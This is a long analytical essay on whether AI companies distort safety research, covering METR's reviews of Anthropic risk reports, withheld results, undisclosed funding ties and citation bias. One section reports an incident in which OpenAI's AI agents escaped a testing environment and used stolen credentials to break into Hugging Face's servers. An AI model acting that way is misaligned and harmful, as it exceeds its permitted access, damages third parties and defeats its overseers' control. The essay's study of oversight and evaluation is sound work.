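For now, the public can sometimes compare a company's judgement with an outsider's on the same question. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low. Its argument consists of eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has failed to notice.

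Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on the quality of the safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk.

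The company and the outsider both said "low", so a coder who recorded only their conclusions would find no difference between them. Checking whether the evidence supported those conclusions would reveal a large difference. This resembles the mismatch that Lundh and colleagues found in industry-sponsored studies, but it doesn't establish a funding effect.

A funding effect is a difference between rates, so a single report can't show one. METR might have been just as critical of a risk assessment by a university or a government, since confidently ruling out misalignment is hard for anyone. METR's review also wasn't a separate study of the same question. Jurkovic and colleagues based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they knew who had written it. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes after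 Anthropic's feedback and kept its conclusions. METR also has its own ties to the field's companies and donors.

The change in Anthropic's own ratings doesn't settle the matter either. The company had rated the same risk "very low" in its previous report, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Its new conclusion was less comfortable for the company but still allowed it to continue.

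METR's other reviews of Anthropic's reports followed a similar pattern. In May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone. Among other faults, Anthropic's summary of an internal survey counted a missing answer as a "no". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from November, accepts that catastrophic risk was low in July but says the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

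Three reviews by one organisation of one company's reports are close to a single case. A fairer test would have outside reviewers rate the risk from many companies' models before seeing the companies' own ratings. Suppose that companies and reviewers were equally likely to be the more reassuring side when they disagreed, and that the cases were independent. If the company was more reassuring in all of the first five disagreements, the result would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level in a two-sided test. Six out of six would be.

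## Withheld results and undisclosed ties

Comparisons between sponsored and independent papers cover only the studies that reached print. A company's published safety papers could be perfectly balanced while its most worrying results stayed on an internal server. To measure what is missing, an investigator needs a list of studies that someone drew up before the results came in:

publication gap = share of welcome results published − share of unwelcome results published

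Journals alone can't supply either share, because they don't show how many studies there were to begin with.

### The antidepressant files

American drug regulators hold a list of trials that can be checked against published results. A company that wants approval for a new drug must report all its mid-stage and late-stage trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which receives the plans before the trials start. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), by Erick Turner and colleagues, compared the FDA's files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with what appeared in medical journals. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) made the same comparison, under the same title, for 30 trials of four newer drugs.

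| | Older drugs | Newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| **Trials the FDA judged positive** | 38 | 15 |
| In print as positive | 37 | 15 |
| **Trials the FDA judged negative or questionable** | 36 | 15 |
| In print as negative or questionable | 3 | 7 |
| In print as if positive | 11 | 2 |
| Not in print | 22 | 6 |

Published articles on the older drugs covered 51 trials, of which 48 (94%) appeared positive. In the FDA's files, 51% of trials were positive. Of the trials with positive results, 97% were published, compared with 39% of the others, a gap of 58 percentage points. The gap rises to 89 points if the other trials count as published only when their results were reported faithfully. The drugs' average advantage over a placebo looked 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's files.

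Selective publication became less common with the newer drugs. The share of negative trials reported faithfully rose to 47%, from 11% based on the update's slightly revised count of the older trials. The exaggeration of the drugs' effect halved, from 0.10 to 0.05 standard deviations, but the newer drugs also had smaller effects, so in relative terms it fell only from 32% to about 21%. When Turner and colleagues counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved, the exaggeration disappeared.

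The remaining problem was concentrated in two drugs. Five of the six unpublished trials tested vilazodone, and the sixth tested desvenlafaxine. Two more desvenlafaxine trials had each failed, but the only article about them pooled their data and did not use the planned method for handling patients who dropped out. The pooled result was statistically significant, but it would not have been with the planned method.

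Readers cannot detect changes of this kind without the original plan. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy of treatments* added newer trials to the 2008 set, for a total of 105. Of the 52 that the FDA had not judged positive, 25 were published. Ten of those appeared positive in print because the articles left out unfavourable outcomes or swapped the main outcome for a secondary one. Another five had abstracts concluding that the treatment worked.

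Turner's group could not tell in 2008 whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them. That ambiguity would matter less in AI, because a company can post a paper on its own website the day it is finished.

New rules probably contributed to the improvement. From 2005, leading journals required researchers to register a trial in advance if they wanted to publish it, and a 2007 law made registration compulsory for many trials. But antidepressant makers also faced lawsuits and bad publicity, so they might have become more open even without the rules. The law was laxly enforced, and more than $5 billion in accrued fines remained uncollected when the update appeared.

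### Why AI safety has no such register

No regulator requires companies to submit all their safety studies before releasing an AI model, so nobody outside a company knows how many it has run. A register of these studies would also be harder to design than the one for drug trials. A drug trial needs patients, a budget and a written protocol, whereas a safety researcher can try a dozen versions of an experiment in an afternoon and abandon most of them for mundane reasons. Registering every version would make the important experiments hard to find. A workable rule might cover only experiments that use more than a set amount of computing power and those that inform a decision to release a model. The register would have to record each experiment's planned measure, or companies could report a different one, as happened in the desvenlafaxine article.

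For now, investigators have to rely on indirect evidence of withheld results. Publication counts are the easiest to collect, but they don't show whether the unpublished papers were alarming or reassuring.

Leaks and testimony can reveal what a withheld paper contained. In October 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic a month earlier, was due to appear at a New York City Council hearing alongside representatives of large AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). The council's speaker had urged AI whistleblowers to testify. But people who come forward are unusually unhappy or brave, and they know only their own part of the company.

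Court records are better evidence, because a judge can order a company to hand over documents it would rather keep private. They are also slow to appear. Judge Sarokin's opinion on the tobacco industry's special projects came 26 years after the first one. The copyright suits against AI developers are more likely to produce documents about training data than about safety findings.

When a company publicly promises a document, outsiders can see if it fails to arrive. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter in August 2025 accusing the company of breaking its safety commitments when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, because a safety report came late. Lateness is easy to prove, but it is weak evidence of motive, and an overdue report may contain nothing embarrassing.

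### Google DeepMind's publication rules

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. Seven current and former staff told the newspaper that the company had introduced stricter vetting and more bureaucracy to protect its lead, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

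The restrictions they described went beyond trade secrets. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that managers held some papers for up to six months and refused others that contained sensitive information about the Gemini models or comparisons that made Gemini look bad. The company also blocked some papers on vulnerabilities in other developers' systems to avoid appearing hostile. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* names OpenAI's models among those whose weaknesses went unreported.

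DeepMind replied that it still shared a great deal of research, but acknowledged that its policy had changed. The change followed its 2023 merger with Google Brain, Google's other main AI research group. Semafor's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* describes AI companies in general as withholding research they might once have shared.

Blocking the papers about rivals looks more like a truce than simple self-promotion, with each company sparing the others in the hope of the same treatment. A company that published whatever made it look good would have been glad to expose flaws in OpenAI's models. A truce may be worse for the safety field than self-promotion, because rivals who attack each other's products at least make the flaws public.

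The rules may also affect who stays. One researcher told the Financial Times that being unable to publish was "a career killer", and some had left because of it. If researchers with unwelcome findings are more likely to leave, the rules will gradually reduce their share of the staff.

This is all second-hand testimony, mostly anonymous, and it concerns AI research in general. None of the reports identifies a particular safety paper that DeepMind suppressed.

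### OpenAI's economists

The economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI in September 2025. In a farewell message, he wrote that the company's economic research team was torn between doing serious research and acting as its "de facto advocacy arm". Wired reported the message that December, and eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) summarises Wired's report. At least one other team member had left. Anonymous sources said OpenAI had become more cautious about publishing work on harms such as job losses, and preferred positive findings, such as an estimate that its AI saves users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

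Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* adds that the team's head, Aaron Chatterji, reported to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, known for political damage control. That reporting line provides a motive and an opportunity to stop a paper, but it isn't evidence that anyone did.

OpenAI denied suppressing research. A spokesperson said that the company had expanded its economic work since hiring Chatterji and that the team's analysis covered societal disruption as well as benefits. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had told staff that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects, but that as the leading company in AI it was also expected to take responsibility for outcomes. A manager could follow that message either by publishing a forecast of job losses with a proposed remedy or by withholding the forecast until there was a remedy.

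Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, had raised a related complaint when he left earlier, in October 2024. According to eWeek, he said he was struggling to publish on every subject he cared about because OpenAI's high profile meant that so many people now reviewed its outputs from different angles. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI was also disbanding his AGI (artificial general intelligence) Readiness team and moving its members elsewhere. Brundage's explanation could be true even if nobody disliked his conclusions. A cautious review process may delay everything, but it would still harm the field more on controversial subjects, where reviewers have more to object to.

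Job losses are outside most definitions of AI safety, so the dispute is only indirect evidence about safety research. It is still useful because trade secrecy explains little of it, as competitors can't use an estimate of clerical job losses to build a better model.

### Three dismissals after the Hugging Face hack

In the case closest to safety findings, OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that a group of its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the incident, and they published their report in late August.

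About a month later OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact for the investigation, said OpenAI told him verbally, without details, that he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR. Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation, recalled being told that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, with the implication that he had leaked company secrets. He denied leaking any. Jasmine Wang, a programme manager, was accused of reading an executive's email. She said she had been given access for recruiting work and had asked the IT department to remove it.

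OpenAI gave a different account, saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but about clear breaches of its rules on sensitive information, according to a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told NPR that each of the three had broken the rules more than once and that the breaches went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluator. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, notes that the company did not disclose the specific reasons.

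In a joint letter on 8 October, the three denied leaking concerns about whether people could still monitor OpenAI's newest model, a subject the news site The Information had covered in September. They said their dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak, and they feared OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access. OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations and remained committed to outside evaluation. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

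No safety finding is known to have been lost in this case, and the METR and Redwood report was already public. The dispute is about whether staff will feel free to pass on the next finding. Companies need rules about confidential information, and a safety researcher can break them like anyone else. OpenAI's records would show whether it had dismissed people for similar breaches unrelated to safety. The researchers' prediction about auditors is easier to check from outside. Evaluators could publish how many staff they interviewed and which records they saw after each incident, and compare that with what OpenAI allowed in August.

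### Telling suppression from secrecy

Companies can have good reasons to withhold a paper, such as denying help to competitors or attackers. The reported restrictions differ in how well these reasons explain them:

| Material reportedly held back | Useful to competitors | Useful to attackers | Unwelcome to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical details of Gemini | Yes | Possibly | No |
| Comparisons in which Gemini does badly | Slightly | No | Yes |
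| Weaknesses in rivals' models | Slightly | Yes | No |
| Findings about job losses | No | No | Yes |

The cases in the second and fourth rows look most like suppression. The third could be a security matter, although DeepMind's staff reported a diplomatic reason.

An investigator with access to a company's internal results could go further and compare publication rates for reassuring and alarming results that would be equally useful to competitors and attackers. In a hypothetical example, a company has 50 reassuring results and 50 alarming ones. It publishes 30 of the reassuring results (60%) and 15 of the alarming ones (30%), which looks like suppression. But 30 of the alarming results and ten of the reassuring ones contain details of working attacks, and the company publishes none of those. It publishes 75% of the rest in each group (30 of 40 reassuring results and 15 of 20 alarming ones),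 so security accounts for the whole gap.

The investigator would have to decide what counts as dangerous detail without knowing whether the company had published the result. Otherwise a company could call anything embarrassing a security risk. The investigator would also have to compare how long alarming and reassuring results of the same kind took to appear. If the alarming ones typically took six months longer, the model they described might have been replaced by the time anyone read them.

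### Ties that papers don't declare

Readers need to know who has supported a paper's authors to judge it, but they may lack this information too. The most detailed evidence on this from a technology field is about social media research. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They checked whether each of the 1,210 authors had worked for, collaborated with or taken money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. They counted a tie as disclosable if it fell within the period the journal's rules covered, which was three to five years depending on the journal.

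At least one author had a disclosable tie in 49% of the articles. A reader could have identified a tie from the article itself, including the authors' affiliations and acknowledgements, in only 20%. Among the 227 articles that declared no competing interests, 42% had a disclosable tie. Past collaboration was the most common kind of tie, followed by funding. Authors with long histories of company support were not clearly more likely to declare it than authors with one year of support.

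Only 21% of the social media researchers had a company tie. The share of articles with ties was higher, at 49%, because a single tied author is enough to put a whole article in the tied group. Support was very unequal. Bak-Coleman and colleagues counted each year of funding from or collaboration with one company as a company-year, and the top tenth of authors accounted for 79% of the total. One author had 33 company-years, against an average of 1.27. Some of this inequality exists because most authors had no ties. If the fifth who had ties had shared the support equally, the top tenth would still have held nearly half.

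Authors with six or more of these articles almost always had a tie to one of the companies. The companies may have helped them succeed, or sought them out because they were already successful. Prolific authors also have more co-authors, so they are more likely to have worked with someone at Meta.

Some of the articles' editors and reviewers also had company ties. Of 80 academics who acted as editors, 34% had at least one tie, and editors with a recent tie handled about a third of the articles that had an academic editor. None of the articles disclosed these ties. Of the 82 reviewers whose names were public, 30% had recent ties. Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate from these figures that about one article in five had no company ties among its authors, editors and reviewers. That estimate depends on anonymous reviewers having ties at a similar rate to the few who were named.

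They also sorted the articles into five topics. Articles with ties were over-represented in research on misinformation sharing, which included many experiments on why people pass on false headlines. They were under-represented in research on platform dynamics, such as how a network's structure affects what spreads. Research on sharing directs attention to users' choices, while research on platform dynamics directs it to the product. This is the pattern one would expect if the companies had steered the field. Cost might explain part of it, since experiments on volunteers need money and a model of a network may need only a computer. The share of tied articles was about average in research on mental health, where the companies have a lot to lose. The study can't show whether company support changed researchers' topics or went to people who had already chosen them.

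Bak-Coleman and colleagues declared their own ties in unusual detail, including Microsoft funding for a centre that two of them belong to. They did not release their data, because it would identify individuals, so other researchers would have to rebuild the dataset to check the results.

### What the editors' CVs revealed

The study identified company funding from acknowledgements in published papers and companies' announcements of awards. Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked how much this missed by using the editors' CVs, which list grants that may never have led to a paper. Public data revealed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor, with a plausible range of 5% to 25%. Meta and Google accounted for most of the missing years.

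The method therefore detected about 14% of the years in which people were funded. It detected a larger share of the people themselves, because one visible year is enough to identify someone. If each year had an independent 14% chance of being visible, the method would detect 14% of people with one year of funding, 53% of those with five and 78% of those with ten. It would mostly find long-term recipients and miss people who had taken a single grant, which would make funding look more concentrated than it was. The 79% figure may therefore be somewhat too high, although it also includes collaborations, which are visible in joint papers.

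### The same study in AI safety

No published study appears to have measured undisclosed company ties across AI safety papers. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, which Bak-Coleman wrote alone, maps staff moves and donations, but only for organisations that evaluate AI models. The closest study that Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite is Bosten and Kleinberg's 2025 study of conflicts of interest in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language.

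A study of AI safety that relied on public data could badly undercount industry ties. Suppose 500 of 1,000 papers had company support, and public data revealed it for 14% of those 500. The investigator would identify 70 papers and report that 7% of the field had ties, when the true figure was 50%. Dividing 7% by the share of ties that public data reveals gives the right answer only if that share is known. With the range of 5% to 25% from the editors' CVs, the corrected figure could be anything from 28% to an impossible 140%.

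Missed ties would also hide a funding effect. If 60% of the supported papers and 40% of the others reached conclusions that favoured the companies, the true ratio would be 1.5. But the investigator would have counted the 430 missed supported papers in the comparison group, raising its favourable share to 49%. The apparent ratio would be 1.22, and someone might reasonably conclude that company money mattered little.

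Sensitivity in AI safety could be higher or lower than 14%. Company employees usually give their affiliation, and fellowships often announce their fellows. But many safety papers first appear as preprints or blog posts, where no journal requires a declaration. Much of the companies' help is early access to a model or free computing power, which may never appear in a list of grants. Shares in a company are even harder to trace, and the social media study could not detect them.

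An investigator could measure the sensitivity directly by asking a random sample of authors for a confidential list of every company that had given them money, computing power, access or shares, then checking how much of that support was publicly visible. With 100 company-years of support in the sample, the investigator could estimate a sensitivity of 14% to within about 7 percentage points. Getting within 3 or 4 points would take about 400 company-years, or more if a few authors accounted for most of them.

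## Whose work is cited

A field could publish plenty of criticism of AI companies and still take most of its ideas from the companies' own papers. Citations are a rough guide to which papers researchers build on, and outsiders can count them by the million.

### Impact, insularity and recency

Citation impact is how often other papers cite a group's work. Recency is how new the papers are that the group itself cites. Insularity is how far the group favours its own work:

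insularity = share of the group's citations that go to its own papers − the group's share of the papers it could have cited

If industry has captured the field, company papers are likely to attract more citations than equally good papers from elsewhere, because researchers who want a company's money, jobs or access have a reason to cite its work. Authors with company ties are also likely to cite one another heavily and to favour recent work over older papers, including those that set out the field's original goals.

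Some studies instead measure insularity by comparing how often companies and academics cite company work. As with research topics, a shrinking gap could result from either healthy exchange or thorough capture. Zhao, Zhao and Zhang (2026) examined 17,783 papers on language processing from 2000 to 2022 in *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research*. They found that university and company research grew more alike and that citations between them became more balanced.

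### Company-funded papers at AI conferences

Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, report on all three measures. They collected about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences and identified each paper's funders from its acknowledgements. Of these papers, 4,801 had company funding, 25,190 had funding only from other sources such as governments and charities, and 19,820 named no funder. The data end in 2022 and cover AI in general, not AI safety. They also leave out NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, because the source database didn't include it.

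Much company support does not appear in acknowledgements, as in the social media research described earlier. Even a paper by company staff who thanked no funder would count as unfunded, so the comparison groups probably contain some company-backed papers.

Gnewuch and Ruas devised a Citation Preference Ratio to allow for the different sizes of the groups:

Citation Preference Ratio = citations the group received ÷ (all citations × the group's share of all papers)

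The ratio is a group's share of citations divided by its share of papers, so a ratio of 1 means that the group is cited in proportion to its size. If companies funded 10% of papers and those papers received 15% of citations, the ratio would be 1.5. The ratio for company-funded papers rose from 2019 and had passed 1 by 2021.

According to Gnewuch and Ruas, 12% of company-funded papers had a high citation impact, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of unfunded papers. The comparison isn't fair, because each percentage is the group's h5-index divided by its number of papers. The h5-index is the largest number h such that h papers from the past five years have at least h citations each. It was 570 for company-funded papers and 893 for those with other funding, so a paper with other funding needed 323 more citations to count as high-impact.

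This method favours small groups. Suppose two groups of papers are equally well cited, and in each, 10% of papers have at least 500 citations and 5% have at least 1,000. A group of 5,000 papers would have an h5-index of 500, and 10% of its papers would count as high-impact. A group of 20,000 would have an h5-index of 1,000, and only 5% would count.

Medians avoid this problem. The median company-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for unfunded ones. But funding explains little of the variation in citations. Gnewuch and Ruas report a correlation of 0.133 and conclude that funding accounts for 13.3% of the variation. The usual calculation squares the correlation, which gives about 1.8%.

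The other two effects were small. Company-funded papers cited other company-funded papers at a rate 2 percentage points above the average for all three groups. That average includes the company-funded papers themselves, so the gap with the other two groups was about 3 points. Papers with other funding and unfunded papers each cited their own group at rates even further above average. The work cited by company-funded papers was on average 4.79 years old, compared with 4.92 years for papers with other funding, a difference of about seven weeks.

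### Company papers against university papers

Strauss and colleagues, whose counts of research topics appear earlier, sorted papers by where their authors worked, not by who funded the research. Company papers on generative AI had a mean of 78 citations, compared with 22 for university papers. The means ranged from 32 at Microsoft to 278 at OpenAI among companies, and from 17 to 30 among universities. In safety and reliability research alone, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more total citations than any of the six universities.

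The company advantage remained after Strauss and colleagues adjusted for topic. They estimated the chance that a paper would be among the most-cited 1%, adjusting for whether it was about safety and, if so, which of eight categories it belonged to. Being a company paper raised that chance from at most 2% to around 9%, or about 4.5 times the odds. If 9% of all company papers were in the top 1%, they would fill it about twice over, so the figure presumably describes the most-cited categories. The adjustment left out the year of publication, although older papers have had more time to be cited.

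Other studies of AI also find that company involvement goes with more citations, but they differ on which papers are cited most. In *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (2023), it was papers that companies and universities wrote together, which had three times as many citations as purely university papers. In *Industry and Academic Research in Computer Vision* (2021), purely company papers averaged 23 citations, compared with 11 for joint papers and 10 for academic ones. The computer vision study also ranked papers by PageRank, which gives more weight to citations from influential papers. Academics wrote 67 of the top 100 papers, close to their 73% share of all papers, so the companies' advantage was much smaller on that measure.

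### How matching changes insularity

Companies and academics work on different subjects, which can make company authors look insular even if they cite fairly. This table uses invented figures for 100 citations by company authors:

| Papers available to cite | Number | Company share | Citations by company authors | Of these, to company papers | Expected from company share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
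| Recent work on language models | 2,000 | 60% | 60 | 39 | 36 |
| Everything else | 8,000 | 10% | 40 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 10,000 | 20% | 100 | 43 | 40 |

Company authors give 43% of their citations to company papers, which make up 20% of the literature, so their insularity (the difference between the two) is 23 percentage points. But most of their citations are to recent work on language models, where companies wrote most of the papers. Someone who cited the same subjects and years without favouring anyone would give company papers 40% of their citations. Measured against that 40%, insularity is only 3 points, which could be explained by company authors citing their own earlier papers.

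Gnewuch and Ruas did not match papers by topic for either the 2-point figure or the difference in recency, so both might disappear in a fairer comparison. But if company money drew researchers to language models in the first place, matching by topic would remove that effect along with differences that have nothing to do with the money.

### Why high impact is a weak sign

Company researchers have more computing power and can study models before anyone else, so they can often publish the first or largest experiment on a question. Later authors would cite that experiment whatever they thought of the company. Companies also release software and datasets that other researchers use and cite. Gnewuch and Ruas give the example of the paper that introduced PyTorch, a machine learning library from Meta. A citation to that paper usually means only that someone used the library.

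Well-known authors also tend to be cited more. In *Selective citation in scientific literature*, Urlings, Duyx and colleagues (2019) studied 169 papers on the health effects of bisphenol A, a chemical in plastics. The papers made 808 of the 12,432 citations they could have made to one another. The odds of being cited were about three times as high for papers by the best-known authors as for those by the least-known. AI companies hire well-known researchers and can publicise their papers through press offices and product launches, which probably adds to the effect.

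Gaps in the databases, by contrast, make companies look less influential than they are. OpenAlex, the main database that Strauss and colleagues used, contained no papers from Anthropic, so they collected those from the company's website. They still missed about 13,000 citations to an OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions. Including them would raise the company mean from 78 to about 87.

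A large citation advantage for companies in AI is therefore likely with or without capture, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. But companies don't have this advantage in every field. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (2024) cites a study of Italian science in which purely industry papers had less impact than purely academic ones. This is consistent with the advantage in AI coming from resources particular to AI companies.

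Adjusting for every such resource could also hide capture. Gøtzsche describes a similar problem in medicine in *Citation bias*. Researchers found that studies with statistically significant results attracted twice as many citations as others. The difference disappeared when they adjusted for the journal's prestige, but if prestigious journals prefer significant results, that preference is part of the bias. Similarly, if a company gives early access to its AI models mainly to researchers whose views suit it, and access brings citations, adjusting for access would hide the effect of the company's choices.

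### A stronger sign

Citation bias means that a study's results affect how likely it is to be cited. If company ties cause such a bias, authors with those ties should cite findings critical of companies' methods less often than equally good supportive findings, and this gap should be larger than it is among authors without ties.

The comparison with authors who have no company ties is essential because researchers in general prefer to cite positive results. Gøtzsche reports a review of 52 studies of citation bias across the sciences, which found that papers with statistically significant results received 1.6 times as many citations as others. Critical papers about an AI method will often report that it failed, so authors without company ties might neglect them too.

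An investigator could start with a narrow question, such as whether a company's training method stops models from deceiving users. A panel that didn't know the authors or the results would rate the methods of every paper on the question, and the investigator would match supportive and critical papers of similar quality and age. The investigator would then check which of them later authors had cited:

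criticism gap = share of possible citations to critical papers that authors made − share of possible citations to supportive papers that they made

tie effect = criticism gap among tied authors − criticism gap among untied authors

Suppose there are ten supportive and ten critical papers, and later authors cite them at these rates:

| Later authors | Supportive papers | Critical papers | Criticism gap |
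|---|---|---|---|
| With company ties | 12% | 6% | −6 points |
| Without company ties | 10% | 9% | −1 point |

The tie effect is −5 points. An investigator would need about 105 later papers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, or more if teams reuse their reference lists.

The investigator should exclude citations between papers that share an author, because company-tied researchers probably wrote many of the supportive papers and will naturally cite themselves. *Selective citation in the literature on swimming in chlorinated water* (Duyx, Urlings and colleagues, 2017) covers 36 papers on whether pools cause childhood asthma. The odds that one paper cited another were 5.2 times as high if the two shared an author.

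Coders would also have to account for each paper's age, because a method has to be published before anyone can criticise it. Gøtzsche describes reviews of pneumococcal vaccines that were twice as likely to cite unsupportive trials as supportive ones. All the trials in adults from before 1980 were supportive and almost all the later ones were not, so the reviewers may have been favouring recent work rather than unsupportive results. Coders would also have to read the sentence around each citation, since an author can cite a critical paper only to dismiss it.

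### The closest tests so far

No published study appears to have tried this in AI. The nearest attempt in medicine is Kulkarni, Busse and Shams's (2007) *Characteristics Associated with Citation Rate of the Medical Literature*, which followed 328 articles from three leading journals for about five years. Among industry-funded studies, those with results that favoured the industry received about 22 more citations a year than those without. Among other studies, the difference was 2.5 and not statistically significant. For comparison, the average article received 24 citations a year.

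Kulkarni and colleagues controlled for sample size, medical specialty and journal, and news coverage explained little more. But they did not examine who cited the articles, so the extra citations might have come from authors with company ties, or from doctors everywhere who wanted to discuss a promising new drug. They also didn't exclude self-citations or separate approving citations from critical ones. Some of the industry-funded studies without a favourable result may not have tested a company's product.

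Differences in age can distort citation comparisons, as reviews of alcohol and heart disease show. Golder and McCambridge (2021), in *Alcohol, cardiovascular disease and industry funding*, found 60 systematic reviews, 14 of them by authors who had at some point received alcohol industry funding. All 14 concluded that alcohol protected the heart, compared with 25 of the other 46, and other researchers cited the 14 more widely. The most-cited group of authors with industry funding averaged 529 citations per review. But a group with only public funding averaged 501 for two reviews from 2001 and 2003, so age may explain much of why the 14 were cited more.

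Other studies have parts of the right design. Leng (2018), in *A network analysis of the propagation of evidence*, sorted trials of low-fat diets by whether they supported the diets, and sorted the reviews that cited them by the reviewers' position. Sorting the reviews by the reviewers' company ties instead would give the test described above. Urlings and colleagues planned to examine funding in the bisphenol A literature but couldn't, because none of the 169 papers was funded only by industry.

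*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) maps the links between safety and ethics researchers through joint papers rather than citations, partly because citations are a noisy measure of what researchers think of one another's work. The test of citation bias would also need a reliable list of authors' company ties, because missed ties would hide this bias just as they hide a funding effect.

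## Which way influence runs between companies, donors and the field

Safety researchers may study what AI companies study because the companies offer them money, jobs and access. But some of the companies grew out of the safety field. The field may have influenced the companies instead, or both may have taken their ideas from a small group of people who worried about AI before anyone was making much money from it.

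### Shared founders and ideas

On 27 October 2013, Dario Amodei joined a debate about how to deal with the risk that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue that it might, also took part. OpenAI was founded two years later and Anthropic more than seven years later, and Alexander notes that Amodei wasn't working in the technology industry at the time.

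By 2017 Amodei was at OpenAI, on a two-person safety team with Paul Christiano. He said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which AI developers would neglect safety, and hoped they would cooperate instead. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, as OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. Hedley proposed a coalition of AI developers that would eventually work with an international body. According to Hedley, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win.

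Amodei later co-founded Anthropic. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit that METR later split off from. Hedley now runs Guidelight, which works on AI standards. Anthropic and two of the organisations that hope to check on companies like it therefore all have roots in one small group at OpenAI.

If some people who agreed about AI in 2017 later joined a company and others joined its evaluators, the two groups would probably study similar problems even if the company had never tried to influence anyone. Similar research agendas are about as likely with capture as without it, so they are little evidence either way.

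Some influence runs from the field to the companies. METR prototyped an approach in which developers plan stronger safeguards for more capable models, and many AI developers have since adopted policies based on it. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes how it continues to help companies with these policies. This work gives METR a stake in the approach's success, a conflict of interest that a list of its donors would not reveal.

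The 2013 debate supports Alexander's case that the companies did not invent the danger, since Amodei had nothing to sell. It is much weaker evidence against agenda capture, because a person can fear AI without holding the company-friendly view that a safety-minded company should be at the frontier. In 2022 Amodei said that Anthropic needed models close to the state of the art to study the safety problems of the most advanced AI, but that it shouldn't race ahead of other developers. By February 2026 investors valued the company at $380 billion. An early fear of AI doesn't explain how Amodei, or the researchers who share that fear, came to hold the company-friendly view.

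### How agreement can hide dependence

A group that shares its origins with a company can still become dependent on it later, and the shared origins make the dependence harder to notice. Suppose an evaluator and a company have agreed about AI since 2017. The evaluator comes to rely on the company for access to models, and its staff make friends there. This changes none of its reports, because the company can accept the evaluator's honest conclusions. The dependence matters only when they disagree about something important, and until then nobody has seen how the evaluator would behave. A researcher who disagreed with the company from the start would have felt the pressure much sooner.

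A long record of agreement is poor evidence of independence. Disagreements are better evidence, and METR has publicly criticised Anthropic in its reviews of the company's risk reports. But METR accepted in each review that the risk was low, so the reviews don't show what would happen if it concluded that Anthropic had to stop training a model.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some company staff. Gyges points out that an accountant would normally have to withdraw from auditing someone they had lived with or dated. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands and can end the arrangement at any time.

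The last point is the strongest because it doesn't depend on anyone's friendships. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". The first major result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

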